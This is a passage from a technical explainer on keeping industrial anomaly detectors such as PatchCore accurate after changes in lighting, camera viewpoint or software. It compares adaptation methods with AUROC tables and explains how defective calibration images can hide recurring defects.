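Most of the gain disappeared on unseen parts, probably because SPARC removes whatever is peculiar to the eight parts it has seen. All eight are good, so other photographs of them get lower scores while the scores of defective parts stay the same. A factory normally inspects each part once, so the gain on unseen parts is the better guide.

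SPARC can also make a detector worse where conditions haven't changed. With features from CLIP, it lowered PatchCore's score from 90.5% to 74.2% on the *RAD* images of a metal platform. Because SPARC works position by position, it also needs parts to lie in the same place in every image, so it isn't suitable for loose screws.

### Results for a new viewpoint

Renormaly's first correction simulates changes in lighting, colour and background, so it does not cover a moved camera. Cao and colleagues state that a new viewpoint calls for images from the new setup. Their results on AeBAD separate the conditions:

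| Image-level AUROC (%) | No new images | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 85.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| New background | 92.3 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| New lighting | 85.3 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| New viewpoint | 87.6 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.6 |

Four extra images raised the score by 4.0 points both from the new viewpoint and under the original conditions. They therefore seem to improve the detector in general, and the table is weak evidence that they recover performance lost when the camera moves. This detector also had little lost performance to recover, since it scored higher from the new viewpoint than from the original ones.

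Han and colleagues tested FastRef, a detector that builds its reference entirely from the new images. With eight images per condition, it scored 66.7% under AeBAD's original conditions, 73.9% with new lighting and 62.2% from the new viewpoint. The score was lowest from the new viewpoint even though the reference images were taken from it. Eight images may be too few to show how normal blades vary, or defects may be harder to see from that viewpoint.

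RobustAD includes moved and rotated parts, but Cao and colleagues average the scores across all conditions for each product. Four new images raised Renormaly's score from 84.9% to 94.8% for packets, from 79.9% to 87.6% for circuit boards and from 90.7% to 91.5% for metal parts. These averages don't show how much of the gain came from images with a changed position or angle.

### Adapting with unlabelled images

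Verifying images takes a person's time, so some methods adapt to whatever images the line produces, without anyone checking them first. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the network behind PatchCore. It changes only the scale and offset values in the batch-normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range.

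The software matches patches from the new images with patches in the old memory bank, choosing the assignment with the smallest total distance. It then adjusts the network to bring the matched patches closer together. The basic assignment has to match every patch, including defective ones, so the network learns to make scratches resemble good steel.

Liao and colleagues reduce this effect by keeping only the strongest matches and by adding altered copies of the new images, such as quarter-turn rotations. In one batch with 376 defective patches, the software matched 176 to good patches without the copies and 61 with the copies.

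The MVTec AD test images were altered in software. The network was adapted on 20% of the altered images and tested on the rest. PatchCore scored 98.8% on unaltered images.

| Image-level AUROC (%) | PatchCore | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.2 | 87.9 |
| Blur | 91.2 | 96.6 |
| Brightness | 91.9 | 96.4 |
| Low contrast | 60.9 | 84.5 |

The tests on flat images cover only these four changes, so they provide no evidence about a moved camera or a turned part. The quarter turns are also a poor choice for a transistor that must sit in one orientation, because the network may learn to treat a wrongly turned one as normal.

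Alignment can also make a detector worse. TTAC, an older method that summarises the features with bell curves, lowered the average over the four changes from 81.1% to 63.6%. TENT, which also adapts to unlabelled images, did more harm than good when the software differences were small.

### When the new images contain defects

If 1% of parts are defective, a random sample of eight images has an 8% chance of including at least one defective part, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. The old detector can't reliably filter out the defective parts, because the change has raised the scores of good parts.

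With PatchCore, one contaminated image can be enough to hide a recurring defect, because a single stored scratch gives similar scratches a close match.

To measure the effect on SPARC, Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight good images with defective ones. The table gives the resulting change in AUROC on MVTec AD 2, in points.

| Defective images among the eight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
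| PatchCore | +14.8 | +11.7 | +8.0 | +2.6 | −1.7 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +11.5 | +8.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 |

They suggest that a factory with few defects might skip the verification. This seems too optimistic, because the same parts could appear in both calibration and testing. One defective image lowered PatchCore's score by 3.1 points, far more than the 0.6 points it gained on unseen parts. With two defective images, its score for outlining defects was already below the uncorrected level.

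The worst case is a damaged press tool that marks every part. If an engineer mistakes the alarms for a lighting fault and adapts the detector to the latest images, the detector learns to treat the mark as normal. Photographing parts that someone verified before the change avoids this. A few such parts can serve as references, but repeated photographs of them can't replace the 299 independent images needed to set the threshold.

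### Repairing the detector or the line

| What changed | Response |
|---|---|
| Decoder, crop, colour order or other software | Restore the old preprocessing and replay the stored images |
| A knocked camera or failing lamp | Realign or replace it, then run known good parts |
| A new camera model, lamp type or material that will stay | Add verified good images, then reset the threshold with separate ones |
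| Light or viewpoint that no longer shows the defect | Change the lighting or the camera position |
| The parts themselves | Repair the tool and leave the detector alone |

Restoring the software brings back the original pixels, so the old references and threshold remain valid and the engineer needs no new images. Realigning a camera is less exact, but if parts known to be good score as they did before, the engineer can keep the old threshold.

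Adapting the detector is the right response when the old conditions will not return. At one part every ten seconds, the line produces 299 images in 50 minutes, though images collected over several shifts would better represent its normal variation. In the meantime, people can inspect the parts and provide the verified labels.

An engineer should then run parts with known defects through the adapted system, because a correction that removes the effect of the lamp may also erase the stain. With only images of defect-free parts, the engineer can confirm a low false alarm rate but can't detect this failure.
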